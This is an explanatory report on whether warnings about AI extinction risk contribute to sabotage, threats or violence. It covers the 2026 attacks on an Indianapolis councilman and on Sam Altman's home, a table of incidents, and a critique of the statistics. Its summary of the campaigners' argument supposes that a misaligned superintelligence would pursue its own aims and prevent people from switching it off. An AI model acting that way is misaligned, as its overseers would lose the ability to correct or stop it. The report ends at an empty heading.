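# Could Alarm About AI Lead to Sabotage or Violence?

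## What is feared, who is warning, and what counts as violence

Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives and campaigners have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Nearly everyone who takes the warning seriously responds lawfully or does nothing about it. A few people have broken the law in response, or are accused of doing so. In April 2026 the FBI accused Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of attacking the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, according to Duffy's CNN report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. AI companies, their critics and scholars of political violence now argue about whether the warnings contribute to such acts. They use words like "radical", "violence" and "terrorism" to mean different things, so the argument is hard to follow without definitions.

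### The warning and the other fears

An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control. These warnings are about AI that does not exist yet, which campaigners call superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

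The argument is roughly that several companies are trying to build such a system, and nobody knows how to make one reliably want what people want, a problem that researchers call alignment. According to this argument, a system with other aims would pursue them whether or not it hated anyone, and people could not switch it off because it would be better than they are at planning and at foreseeing what they might try. Humans would then be wiped out, as they have wiped out less intelligent species. The protest group Stop AI makes this comparison in its proposal to governments.

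Warnings vary a great deal in strength. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* records. Some of the best-known people giving the warning therefore run the companies it is about. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign that sentence. The campaign around the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a much stronger claim. On its *March to Stop Superintelligence* page, the organizers write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and that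 this is not hyperbole. Their prediction is still conditional on someone building superintelligence, which they want a treaty to prevent.

Far more Americans worry about AI causing job losses and hacking than about it causing human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from October 2026. One third saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.

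Concerns about water and electricity arise from data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll in which most adults were at least somewhat concerned about what data centers would do to local electricity prices, water supply and power outages. Two thirds of respondents in the ABC poll opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, and 72% opposed one in their own community. A separate complaint is that governments and companies use surveillance cameras and software to track people who have done nothing wrong.

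These fears differ from the fear of extinction in ways that matter for violence. Job losses and high power bills are partial harms that laws can reduce or compensate for. Extinction would be total and permanent, so critics of the warnings worry that a believer could justify doing anything to prevent it. But a data center has an address, an owner and a local council that approved it, which gives angry people targets nearby. Whoever fired at an Indianapolis councilman's home in April 2026 left a note about data centers.

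The fears also mix. Stop AI's proposal names human extinction and mass job loss in the same sentence as reasons for its campaign, and it also demands bans on AI-generated images and on AI in mass surveillance. Someone who is drawn in by one complaint can easily pick up the others, which makes it harder to say afterwards which of them moved that person to act.

### The groups that campaign for a pause or a ban

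The pause movement consists of the groups that campaign to pause or stop development of the most advanced AI. Three of them come up throughout the dispute over violence.

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. Through groups in more than 15 countries, it holds lawful protests and organizes pressure on politicians, as da Rui and Fournes describe in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

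Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group founded in 2024, demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI more capable than any one human across all fields. It also demands the destruction of every existing general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023. The group uses protests and nonviolent civil disobedience, including barricading the entrances of AI companies.

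The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, demands that AI development stop altogether until someone solves the alignment problem. It works through research and public outreach, including a draft treaty and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

News reports often call all of this "anti-AI", but the label fits badly. When the newsletter Transformer used it in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI supporters objected that they oppose AGI but like a good deal of other technology. The proposals are mostly consistent with that distinction. PauseAI's (2024) proposal exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,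 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe uses. Stop AI is the exception, because its proposed limit at GPT-4 would cover every leading chatbot now on the market.

The groups differ more in tactics than in aims. Transformer reports that, according to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders started their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) notes that Stop AI's approach resembles that of British climate campaigns such as Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

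All of these organizations are small. PauseAI describes a London march of 300 people as the largest AI safety protest to date. Stop AI drew about 20 people to a press conference on the day one of its organizers went to court. The organizers of the book's march on Washington will set a date once 100,000 people have pledged to come, and their page shows 1,056 pledges. A third of American adults, more than 80 million people, see a high risk of extinction, but only a tiny fraction of them belong to the organized movement. This matters when people explain an attack by pointing to "the movement", because its leaders have little influence over worried people outside it.

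### From lawful protest to attacks on people

Lawful protest includes marches, petitions, and picketing on a public sidewalk. Civil disobedience means breaking the law openly and nonviolently, and accepting arrest.

On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting on the sidewalk a few feet away, according to the prosecutors' account in CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. They refused to move. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. Before the verdict, she told a reporter she was "willing to accept the consequences", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Her lawyer planned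 a necessity defense, which excuses a crime if it prevents a worse harm. By June 2026, a jury had convicted her of four misdemeanors and she had been sentenced to two weeks in jail. Her lawyer said the judge dismissed one of the four counts, interference with a business, on free-speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

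The two sides describe this kind of act differently. An organizer who announced an earlier blockade, in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, stressed the word "peacefully". The district attorney said that the Kaufmyn verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Under the definition above, the door case is civil disobedience because the protesters acted in daylight and stayed for the police, and none of the charges concerned injury or damage. The padlock fits this definition less well, because a lock gives people who want to get past no choice, whereas a person sitting in a doorway appeals to them.

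Courts can treat obstruction as an offense against the people it obstructs. In July 2026, in a case unrelated to AI, another San Francisco jury convicted seven demonstrators who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge to protest the war in Gaza. Davis Vanguard's *San Francisco Jury Hangs on Felony Charges in Golden Gate Bridge Protest* (2026) lists false imprisonment among the misdemeanors. The jury could not agree on the felony conspiracy charges.

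A threat is a statement that puts someone in fear of violence, and the hard case is publishing a home address. The address is often public already, and posting it may be merely rude, but it can also show a frightened or angry reader where to go. American courts look at the context. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled, by six votes to five, that "wanted"-style posters of doctors made by anti-abortion activists, some of which included addresses, were threats. No poster contained an explicit threat, but gunmen had killed several doctors after similar posters named them, and the majority held that the activists knew the new ones would be read as threats. By the same logic, an AI executive's address has a different meaning when it is posted the week after an attack on another executive than when it appears in an old property record.

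Sabotage is deliberate damage to property or equipment meant to stop or punish an activity. For example, someone who objects to police surveillance might smash a street camera that reads license plates. Covering the lens with a bag would also stop the camera for a while, but it wouldn't be sabotage because it damages nothing. If the protester smashes the camera openly and waits to be arrested, the act meets every condition of civil disobedience except, perhaps, nonviolence. People who study protest disagree about whether breaking an object is violent. Some reserve the word for harm to people, while others argue that smashing things frightens people and tends to escalate.

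An attack on technology may reveal little about the attacker's beliefs. Anti-technology extremism is the belief that violence against technology, or against the people behind it, is justified, but a man who breaks one camera may hold no view about technology in general. The people who vandalized Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025 were angry about Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration. In The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*, Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, nonetheless connects that vandalism to the attacks of April 2026.

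Attacks on people are the most extreme acts in the range, and even what counts as one is disputed in court. In April 2026, Moreno-Gama's public defender called the accusations against him a "property crime, at best", but the FBI's complaint describes a document in which he wrote about killing Altman. A fire at an inhabited house damages property and endangers anyone inside, so whether it counts as an attack on people depends heavily on what the attacker intended or was willing to risk.

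### Radicalization and terrorism

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept violence for a cause or to commit it. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko picture these as two separate pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about the cause, through those who sympathize with it and those who think violence for it is justified, to those who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to those who attack civilians. A person's place in one pyramid does not determine their place in the other. Most people who approve of violence never commit any, and some people who commit it joined in for a friend or for excitement and picked up the ideas later.

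After the attack on Altman's home, several X users called it "justified", Duffy reports. On McCauley and Moskalenko's scheme, these users have moved up the opinion pyramid, but their posts are very weak evidence of whether they will ever act. Believing an extinction warning puts a person on neither pyramid, because it is a belief about what machines may do. Kaufmyn, who broke the law without violence, would sit fairly high on the action pyramid, but she has not radicalized in the sense used here, which requires violence.

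A lone actor is a person who attacks without direction from an organization, though often with ties to online communities. Lubrano dislikes the popular phrase "lone wolf" because, he says, such people are "embedded in some sort of digital ecosystem". Others in that ecosystem may have encouraged them, ignored them or tried to talk them out of attacking.

Terrorism here means violence by non-state actors meant to advance a political aim by intimidating a wider public. Official definitions differ on whether damage to property counts. Suppose someone burns down an empty, half-built data center at night to frighten a government into halting construction. This is terrorism under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, which covers serious damage to property, and even serious disruption of an electronic system, if done for a political purpose and to influence the government or intimidate the public. The United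 States criminal code limits domestic terrorism to acts "dangerous to human life", so a prosecutor would have to argue that the fire endangered firefighters or passers-by. A federal regulation on the FBI's duties includes force against "persons or property", so the fire would be covered even if it endangered no one.

One reason to count attacks on property as terrorism is that a fire in an empty building can terrify a town. Another is that arsonists are sometimes wrong about whether anyone is inside. But a definition that covers all political vandalism puts someone who smashes a camera in the same category as a bomber, and gives governments a powerful tool against protest movements. Because definitions differ, two people who agree on the facts can honestly reach counts of "anti-AI terrorism" that differ several-fold.

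### What is in dispute

People disagree most fiercely about what causes the violence. Some blame the extinction warnings. Others hold that the warnings may well be true and that violence does not follow from them. A third group blames lost jobs, unwanted data centers and an unresponsive political system. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person, but they imply very different remedies.

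People also disagree about how violence affects the cause of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. A movement's radical flank is the part that uses more extreme tactics than the rest, and the radical flank effect is the support that moderates gain or lose because of it. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told CNN that radical outbursts have sometimes made the moderates in a movement more credible. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, fears that such outbursts will damage a peaceful movement's reputation.

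Measures that might prevent the next attack include softer language from the people who warn about AI, stricter rules inside the groups, better security and policing, and a political process that gives frightened people some reason to think lawful means might work.

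## Attacks, threats and sabotage on record

Two attacks in the United States in April 2026 dominate the argument about violence and AI. Someone shot at the home of a city councilman who supported a data center. Four days later, a man allegedly firebombed Sam Altman's home and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Neither attack killed anyone. The other incidents on record consist of threats, gunfire, burned robotaxis and smashed cameras, and some may have very little to do with AI.

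### The shooting in Indianapolis

Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the door of Indianapolis city council member Ron Gibson's home while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The shooter left a note with the words "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, the city's Metropolitan Development Commission had approved a zoning change to allow a $500 million data center in Gibson's district. Gibson had publicly supported the project, while residents worried about pollution and its use of water and electricity. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, gives this account in its summary of a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

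Police called the shooting a targeted attack, and the FBI joined the investigation. As of October 24, 2026, Exame knew of no arrest.

The note and the timing make opposition to the data center by far the most likely motive, but they don't show what else the shooter believed. A neighbor worried about the water supply or someone who hates the whole AI industry could have written the same three words. A person who feared extinction from AI might also oppose data centers, because companies train their most advanced AI in them. But no public evidence suggests that the shooter had this fear, and the local dispute is enough to explain the shooting.

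### The attacks in San Francisco

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the second attack, lived in a suburb of Houston, attended community college and worked at a pizzeria. His lawyer said he had no criminal history. The San Francisco District Attorney alleges in *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder and Multiple Other Felonies* (2026) that he came to the city with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets.

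At about 3:30 a.m. on April 10, a 20-year-old Texas man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. It hit the gate and started a small fire, which security staff put out, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty Plea* (2026). He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside", though this is their summary of his words. Police arrested him there. Nobody was injured, the Associated Press reported in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026).

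Police say they found a document titled "Your Last Warning" on Moreno-Gama. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, April 13, 2026) describes its contents. Federal prosecutors say that in the document he called for the killing of AI executives and their investors, listed names and addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama also allegedly emailed a version to his former college on the day of the attacks.

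The document is the main evidence that an extinction warning had something to do with the attack. According to the criminal complaint, Moreno-Gama discussed in it AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", and wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". If authentic, it is unusually direct evidence of motive. But he apparently wrote it for an audience, so it shows how he wanted people to understand the attack, which may not be his whole reason for it. Nearly everything the public knows about the document comes from the prosecution.

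Moreno-Gama had also reportedly talked about "Luigi-ing", which is internet slang, often used as a joke, for killing an executive. The term refers to Luigi Mangione, whom New York prosecutors charged in December 2024 with murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. The remark would prove little on its own, but it fits a document that allegedly called for killing executives. It also suggests that he had a model from outside the AI debate. Moreno-Gama had posted on PauseAI's Discord server too, though PauseAI says he had no role in the group.

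#### The charges

The state case is the more serious one and includes two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at his home. The other charges concern arson, the possession and use of an incendiary device, and threats at OpenAI's headquarters. The San Francisco District Attorney said in April that the state charges carried between 19 years and life in prison. The district attorney listed eleven counts that month, while Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain detained* reported eight in May.

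Federal prosecutors charged him separately with attempting to damage or destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. An incendiary bomb counts as a firearm under this charge, so it need not refer to a gun. There was apparently a gun as well, since a housekeeper found one in a hotel room registered to him two days after the attack, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*.

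Several reports connected the case with terrorism more firmly than prosecutors had. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said that his office would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. The OPB version omits this condition and has Missakian saying that authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". Federal law defines domestic terrorism but contains no general crime of that name, and neither of the two federal charges is a terrorism charge.

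#### The plea and the claim of psychosis

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, 2026. His public defender, Diamond Ward, has argued since his first court appearance in April that he was in an acute mental health crisis. She also said he is on the autism spectrum, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held as defense*. At a bail hearing in May, she told the court that he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. His parents said that he had recently had a breakdown and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment.

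Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan countered that Moreno-Gama had planned the attack, spending weeks arranging to rent a car, get a gun, buy kerosene and drive to California. (According to other reports, he flew.) She called it "frankly luck" that nobody was hurt. She also complained that the defense had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Ward replied that she had provided what she intended to use and owed nothing more until 30 days before trial. Judge Kenneth Wine kept Moreno-Gama in custody. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill" but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, Courthouse News reported.

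The two sides' claims can both be true, because someone with psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality, can still plan for weeks. A psychiatrist's diagnosis in February doesn't establish his mental state on April 10. The legal question is narrower than the public one because attempted murder requires an intent to kill, and Ward says he had no "desire to harm". Until the medical evidence comes out in court, outsiders can't tell how much of "Your Last Warning" reflects an illness.

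The latest detailed report from the courtroom is ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026), dated July 8. Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, a California procedure in which a judge suspends the prosecution while the accused gets treatment. Ward told reporters that the defense was not pursuing diversion for the moment.

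The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the prosecution had enough evidence for a trial. Press coverage leaves the outcome unclear. On October 24, Exame reported that Moreno-Gama had pleaded not guilty to both the state and federal charges, and it mentioned no verdict.

#### Did he act alone?

In June, San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout for him. According to Maxwell, they thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence, since a friend or relative who knew nothing of any plan could have made it. If she did help him, he would no longer count as a lone actor, and the case would look much more serious.

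According to hotel records, Moreno-Gama checked in on April 6, the day of the Indianapolis shooting. If he had been planning for weeks, as the prosecution claims, that shooting can't have given him the idea.

### Gunfire, threats and broken machines

On April 12, two days after the firebombing, there was gunfire near Altman's home. HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization*, a commentary for homeland security professionals, presents this as a second attack on the house. That may be right, but shots near a house are much weaker evidence that someone was targeted than a note at the door, and the motive is still unknown.

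Threats are harder still to interpret, because they take almost no effort to make and a simple tally counts a joke the same as a threat from someone with a weapon and a plan. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported threats to staff at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI had faced a threat in November 2025. In November 2026 a man in South Korea threatened, in a conversation with Claude, to blow up Anthropic's California headquarters, and police raided his home. He was apparently joking after growing frustrated with the chatbot's responses, according to *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal.

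The alleged plot of June 2026 against the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) event at the White House has an even looser connection to AI. Its target was a sporting event hosted by the president. Counting it as anti-AI violence would require good evidence, from the accused people's own words, that AI was a main reason for the plot and not just one of many grievances.

Attacks have damaged machines far more than they have hurt people. Crowds burned Waymo driverless taxis in San Francisco in February 2024 and in Los Angeles in June 2025. The Los Angeles fires happened during protests against immigration raids, so crowds may have targeted the cars mostly because they were expensive, conspicuous and empty.

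People had destroyed more than 240 license plate readers made by Flock Safety by early September 2026, according to Exame's summary of the CSIS study. This is the largest number in the record. The cameras use AI to identify passing cars, and police can search the results.

| Date | Act | Target | Evidence of motive | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 and June 2025 | Arson by crowds | Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles | Mixed; the Los Angeles fires came during immigration protests | No single case |
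| April 6, 2026 | 13 shots fired | Home of councilman Ron Gibson, Indianapolis | "NO DATA CENTERS" note, five days after a zoning decision | No arrest known as of October 24, 2026 |
| April 10, 2026 | Firebombing, then attempted break-in and threats | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Document about "our impending extinction"; defense claims acute psychosis | Daniel Moreno-Gama accused; not guilty pleas to state and federal charges as of October 24, 2026 |
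| April 12, 2026 | Gunfire | Near Altman's home; intended target uncertain | Unknown | Unclear |
| June 2026 | Alleged plot | UFC event at the White House | Connection to AI uncertain | Unclear |
| July 2026 (date of report) | Threats | Anthropic staff | Uncertain | Unclear |
| Up to early September 2026 | Destruction of more than 240 cameras | Flock Safety license plate readers | Opposition to surveillance likely in many cases | Many separate local incidents |
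| November 2026 | Bomb threat in a chat with Claude | Anthropic's headquarters | Frustration with the chatbot; apparently a joke | Police raid reported December 3, 2026 |

### Sorting the cases by motive

Of the acts in the table, only the San Francisco attacks have a documented link to fear of extinction. If the prosecution is right, they are also the most serious. The argument that extinction warnings cause violence therefore depends, in this table, on one accused man whose lawyer says he was psychotic.

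The Indianapolis shooting has a clear link to data centers. It was at least as dangerous as the firebombing, since the shooter fired 13 times at an occupied house. Yet it gets much less attention in the debate about AI, partly because Altman is famous and partly because there is no suspect whose writings people can study.

Opposition to surveillance probably accounts for most of the damaged objects, but the total of 240 doesn't include information about who broke each camera or why. Some of the vandals may have been bored, drunk or worried about a speeding ticket. Opponents of surveillance have objected to license plate readers for years without any interest in superintelligence. The presence of AI in the cameras is a weak reason to put these opponents in the same movement as people who fear extinction.

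The remaining cases belong under "other or unknown". They include the April 12 gunfire, the alleged UFC plot, the robotaxi fires and the threats to Anthropic's staff. The South Korean case belongs there too, although it is fairly clear that the man acted out of annoyance with a product.

Established extremists make incidents even harder to classify. Exame reports that members of white supremacist organizations in Michigan and Texas have used banners and stickers to link opposition to data centers with antisemitic messages. If one of them attacked a data center, a researcher could reasonably file the case under either data centers or antisemitism.

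### The CSIS verdict

*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), published by CSIS on October 22, is the most thorough assessment of this record so far. It concludes that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism in the United States, but that the known cases don't amount to a wave. According to Exame's summary, the study found no link between the two April attackers, no organization that directed them, and no sign of a campaign by independent attackers who inspire one another. None of the attacks it examined caused a death.

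CSIS counts both April attacks as terrorism. Its definition requires an intent to kill as well as a political aim, so it excludes the smashed cameras.

The classification also depends on intent, which no court is known to have established in either case. Nobody has identified the Indianapolis shooter, and Moreno-Gama's lawyer denies that he wanted to hurt anyone. CSIS reasonably infers intent from the 13 shots fired at a house at night and from the document that police say they found, but a jury would need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

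The finding of no deaths depends on which cases a researcher includes. It leaves out the Zizians, a small group with roots in the Bay Area's AI safety scene. Prosecutors have linked members of the group to several killings, though the members' motives are a separate and difficult question.

Other security writers read the April attacks similarly. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* argues that they don't prove that a unified movement exists or that all anti-AI sentiment is dangerous. They do show that a grievance about technology can become personal and violent, though two cases are a very poor guide to how often that will happen.

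### Why so few cases cannot show a trend

Critics have disputed McCabe's use of small numbers before. In 2025 he and Daniel Byman published a CSIS study claiming that left-wing terrorism in the United States was on pace for its most violent year in more than three decades. Michael Jensen and Amy Cooter replied that the claim rested on five plots and attacks over nearly seven months. Homeland Security Newswire's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) reproduces the core of their criticism.

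CSIS's figures showed a 400% increase on the year before, from one incident to five. Jensen and Cooter compared such events to shark attacks, which are so rare that a few more or fewer make a huge percentage difference. They also said it was premature to announce that left-wing attacks had overtaken right-wing ones with a quarter of the year still to go.

They also objected that counting incidents hides how deadly they are. By CSIS's own data, left-wing attacks killed 13 people from 2016 to the middle of 2025, while jihadist attacks killed 82 and right-wing attacks killed 112. One jihadist attack, the car ramming in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, killed 14 people, more than all the left-wing attacks over the whole period.

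The AI record is even smaller. By April 11, 2026, there had been two attacks in five days, a rate that would come to nearly 150 a year. The CSIS study published in October still discussed the same two attacks.

Yearly counts of attacks can vary widely by chance. If attacks happened independently at a steady average of two a year, about one year in seven would have none and about one in seven would have four or more. If a quiet year came just before a busy one, newspapers would report a surge in violence even though the underlying danger had not changed. Two attacks in a year are also statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from about one every four years to about seven a year. Attacks may also inspire imitators, which would cluster them and make the yearly counts vary even more.

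With so few attacks, the absence of deaths so far is also weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If half of all such attacks killed somebody, two in a row would still cause no deaths a quarter of the time. Trevisan's remark about luck is therefore fair, even if her account of the accused man's intentions turns out to be wrong.

Decisions about which incidents to include affect the count as much as chance does. Counting the April 12 gunfire as an attack on Altman raises that month's total from two to three, though no motive is known. Publicity can also inflate the figures. Since April 2026, police and reporters have had a reason to look for mentions of AI in a suspect's writings, so they may find motives they would have overlooked in 2023.

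The camera figure is large enough to avoid the problem of small numbers, but it counts cameras rather than attackers, and one person can destroy a dozen cameras. A cumulative total also can't show whether the destruction is speeding up. Measuring that would require yearly figures and the number of cameras installed each year, because a company that puts up more cameras will lose more of them even if the public is no angrier.

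Because there have been so few attacks, the details of each case are more informative than the total. Exame lists developments that would change the CSIS assessment, including coordination between attackers, copied methods, open support for violence among extremist communities or organized groups, and a spreading belief that protests and elections can't stop the technology.

By this standard, the April 12 gunfire is the most important unsolved case in the table. If the shooter was imitating the firebombing, it would be the first known case of one attack on an AI executive inspiring another. There is no known imitator on record if the shots had nothing to do with Altman, even though "Your Last Warning" allegedly called for imitators.

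## The view that extinction warnings radicalize people

Within days of the San Francisco firebombing, a former White House adviser, a newsletter writer and an OpenAI executive had all linked it to the way people talk about AI. Their claims differed slightly, but together they make an argument worth taking seriously: if you tell millions of people that a few companies are about to kill everyone, you should expect somebody to try to stop those companies by force.

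### What its holders say

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has made the most detailed case for this view. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was creating "the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, whose mail bombs killed three people in a campaign against industrial society. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes her view that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicalized "even without explicit calls for violence".

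Her main example before April 2026 was Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, whom she wrote about at length in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. On a podcast in October 2024, Kirchner said a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. He also wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. Stop AI said that in November 2025 he assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, which the company locked down. Kirchner vanished, and no attack followed. Goldman reported in mid-April 2026 that he was still missing.

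The podcast remark suggests how an extinction warning could make people more willing to commit crimes. Someone who expects the world to end in three years has much less to lose by going to prison. This is the strongest part of Weiss-Blatt's case. But she collected Kirchner's statements after he was in the news, so her method can't show how many people said similar things and hurt nobody. Wynd Kaufmyn, for example, campaigned under the same slogans and stayed nonviolent.

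Weiss-Blatt also read posts by Moreno-Gama and concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had shaped a long process of radicalization, according to Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026). In December 2025 Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's Discord server that "it's time to actually act". The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) reports that his username was "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI (2026) counts 34 messages from him in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

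These posts are good evidence that he took the warnings seriously, but poor evidence of what he would have done without them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to kill everyone if companies stay on their present course, makes this point in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. Nobody knows how much the rhetoric changed Moreno-Gama, or how much his existing views led him to seek out the server. His question to Stop AI suggests that he was already considering violence when he arrived there. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, illness is a third possible influence, and it could have combined with the other two.

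Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, blames the pause movement more directly. He wrote on X that its rhetoric was "out of control" and that its potential to cause violence no longer seemed hypothetical, The Straits Times reports. In other posts, which The AI Daily Brief paraphrases, he argued that the certainty of the warnings makes them dangerous. He complained that people in the movement call people like him murderers and traitors, and he compared its leaders' condemnations of violence to the disclaimer "this is not financial advice".

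The complaint about disclaimers is almost impossible to answer, since a group that has condemned violence can only condemn it again. Jordan Schachtel, who is at least as hostile to the movement, thinks the condemnations seem sincere but argues in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* that the ideas are dangerous anyway. He also counts the gunfire of April 12 as a second attempt to target Altman. But according to news reports that Mowshowitz quotes, police booked two people for negligent discharge, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the incident had no connection to Altman. The gunfire is therefore very weak evidence about the effects of rhetoric, and it seems unlikely to have been an imitation of the firebombing.

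Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was vaguer. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". In the fuller account by Angelo (2026), *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Lehane criticized both "doomers" with a dark view of humanity and people who promise everyone a beachside home and days spent painting watercolors. He wanted AI companies to explain the benefits better. In these remarks he didn't say which statements were irresponsible or how any of them had led to the attack, so his accusation is hard to check.

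The only OpenAI employee known by name to have objected to Lehane's remarks is Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment. He wrote publicly that it was bad for public debate to lump all AI critics together as "doomers" and to suggest that they shouldn't voice their concerns. He accepted that a small number of bad actors may have encouraged the violence. He later took back part of his objection. Duffy reports that Wolfe said Lehane's full quotes had changed his impression, because Lehane had acknowledged legitimate reasons to have questions about AI.

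Wolfe's original complaint fits other commentators better than Lehane. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) says that "AI doomers" have begun attacking tech offices and chief executives, although only one man is accused in the San Francisco case.

Hours after the attack, Altman published a statement with a photo of his husband and their toddler, which he hoped would dissuade the next attacker. "Words have power too," he wrote (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*). He was referring to a New Yorker investigation, published days earlier, in which many anonymous sources called him deceptive. That article was about his honesty, not the risk of extinction, and Altman later said he regretted calling it "incendiary". In his original statement, he also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked everyone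 to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

### The argument, premise by premise

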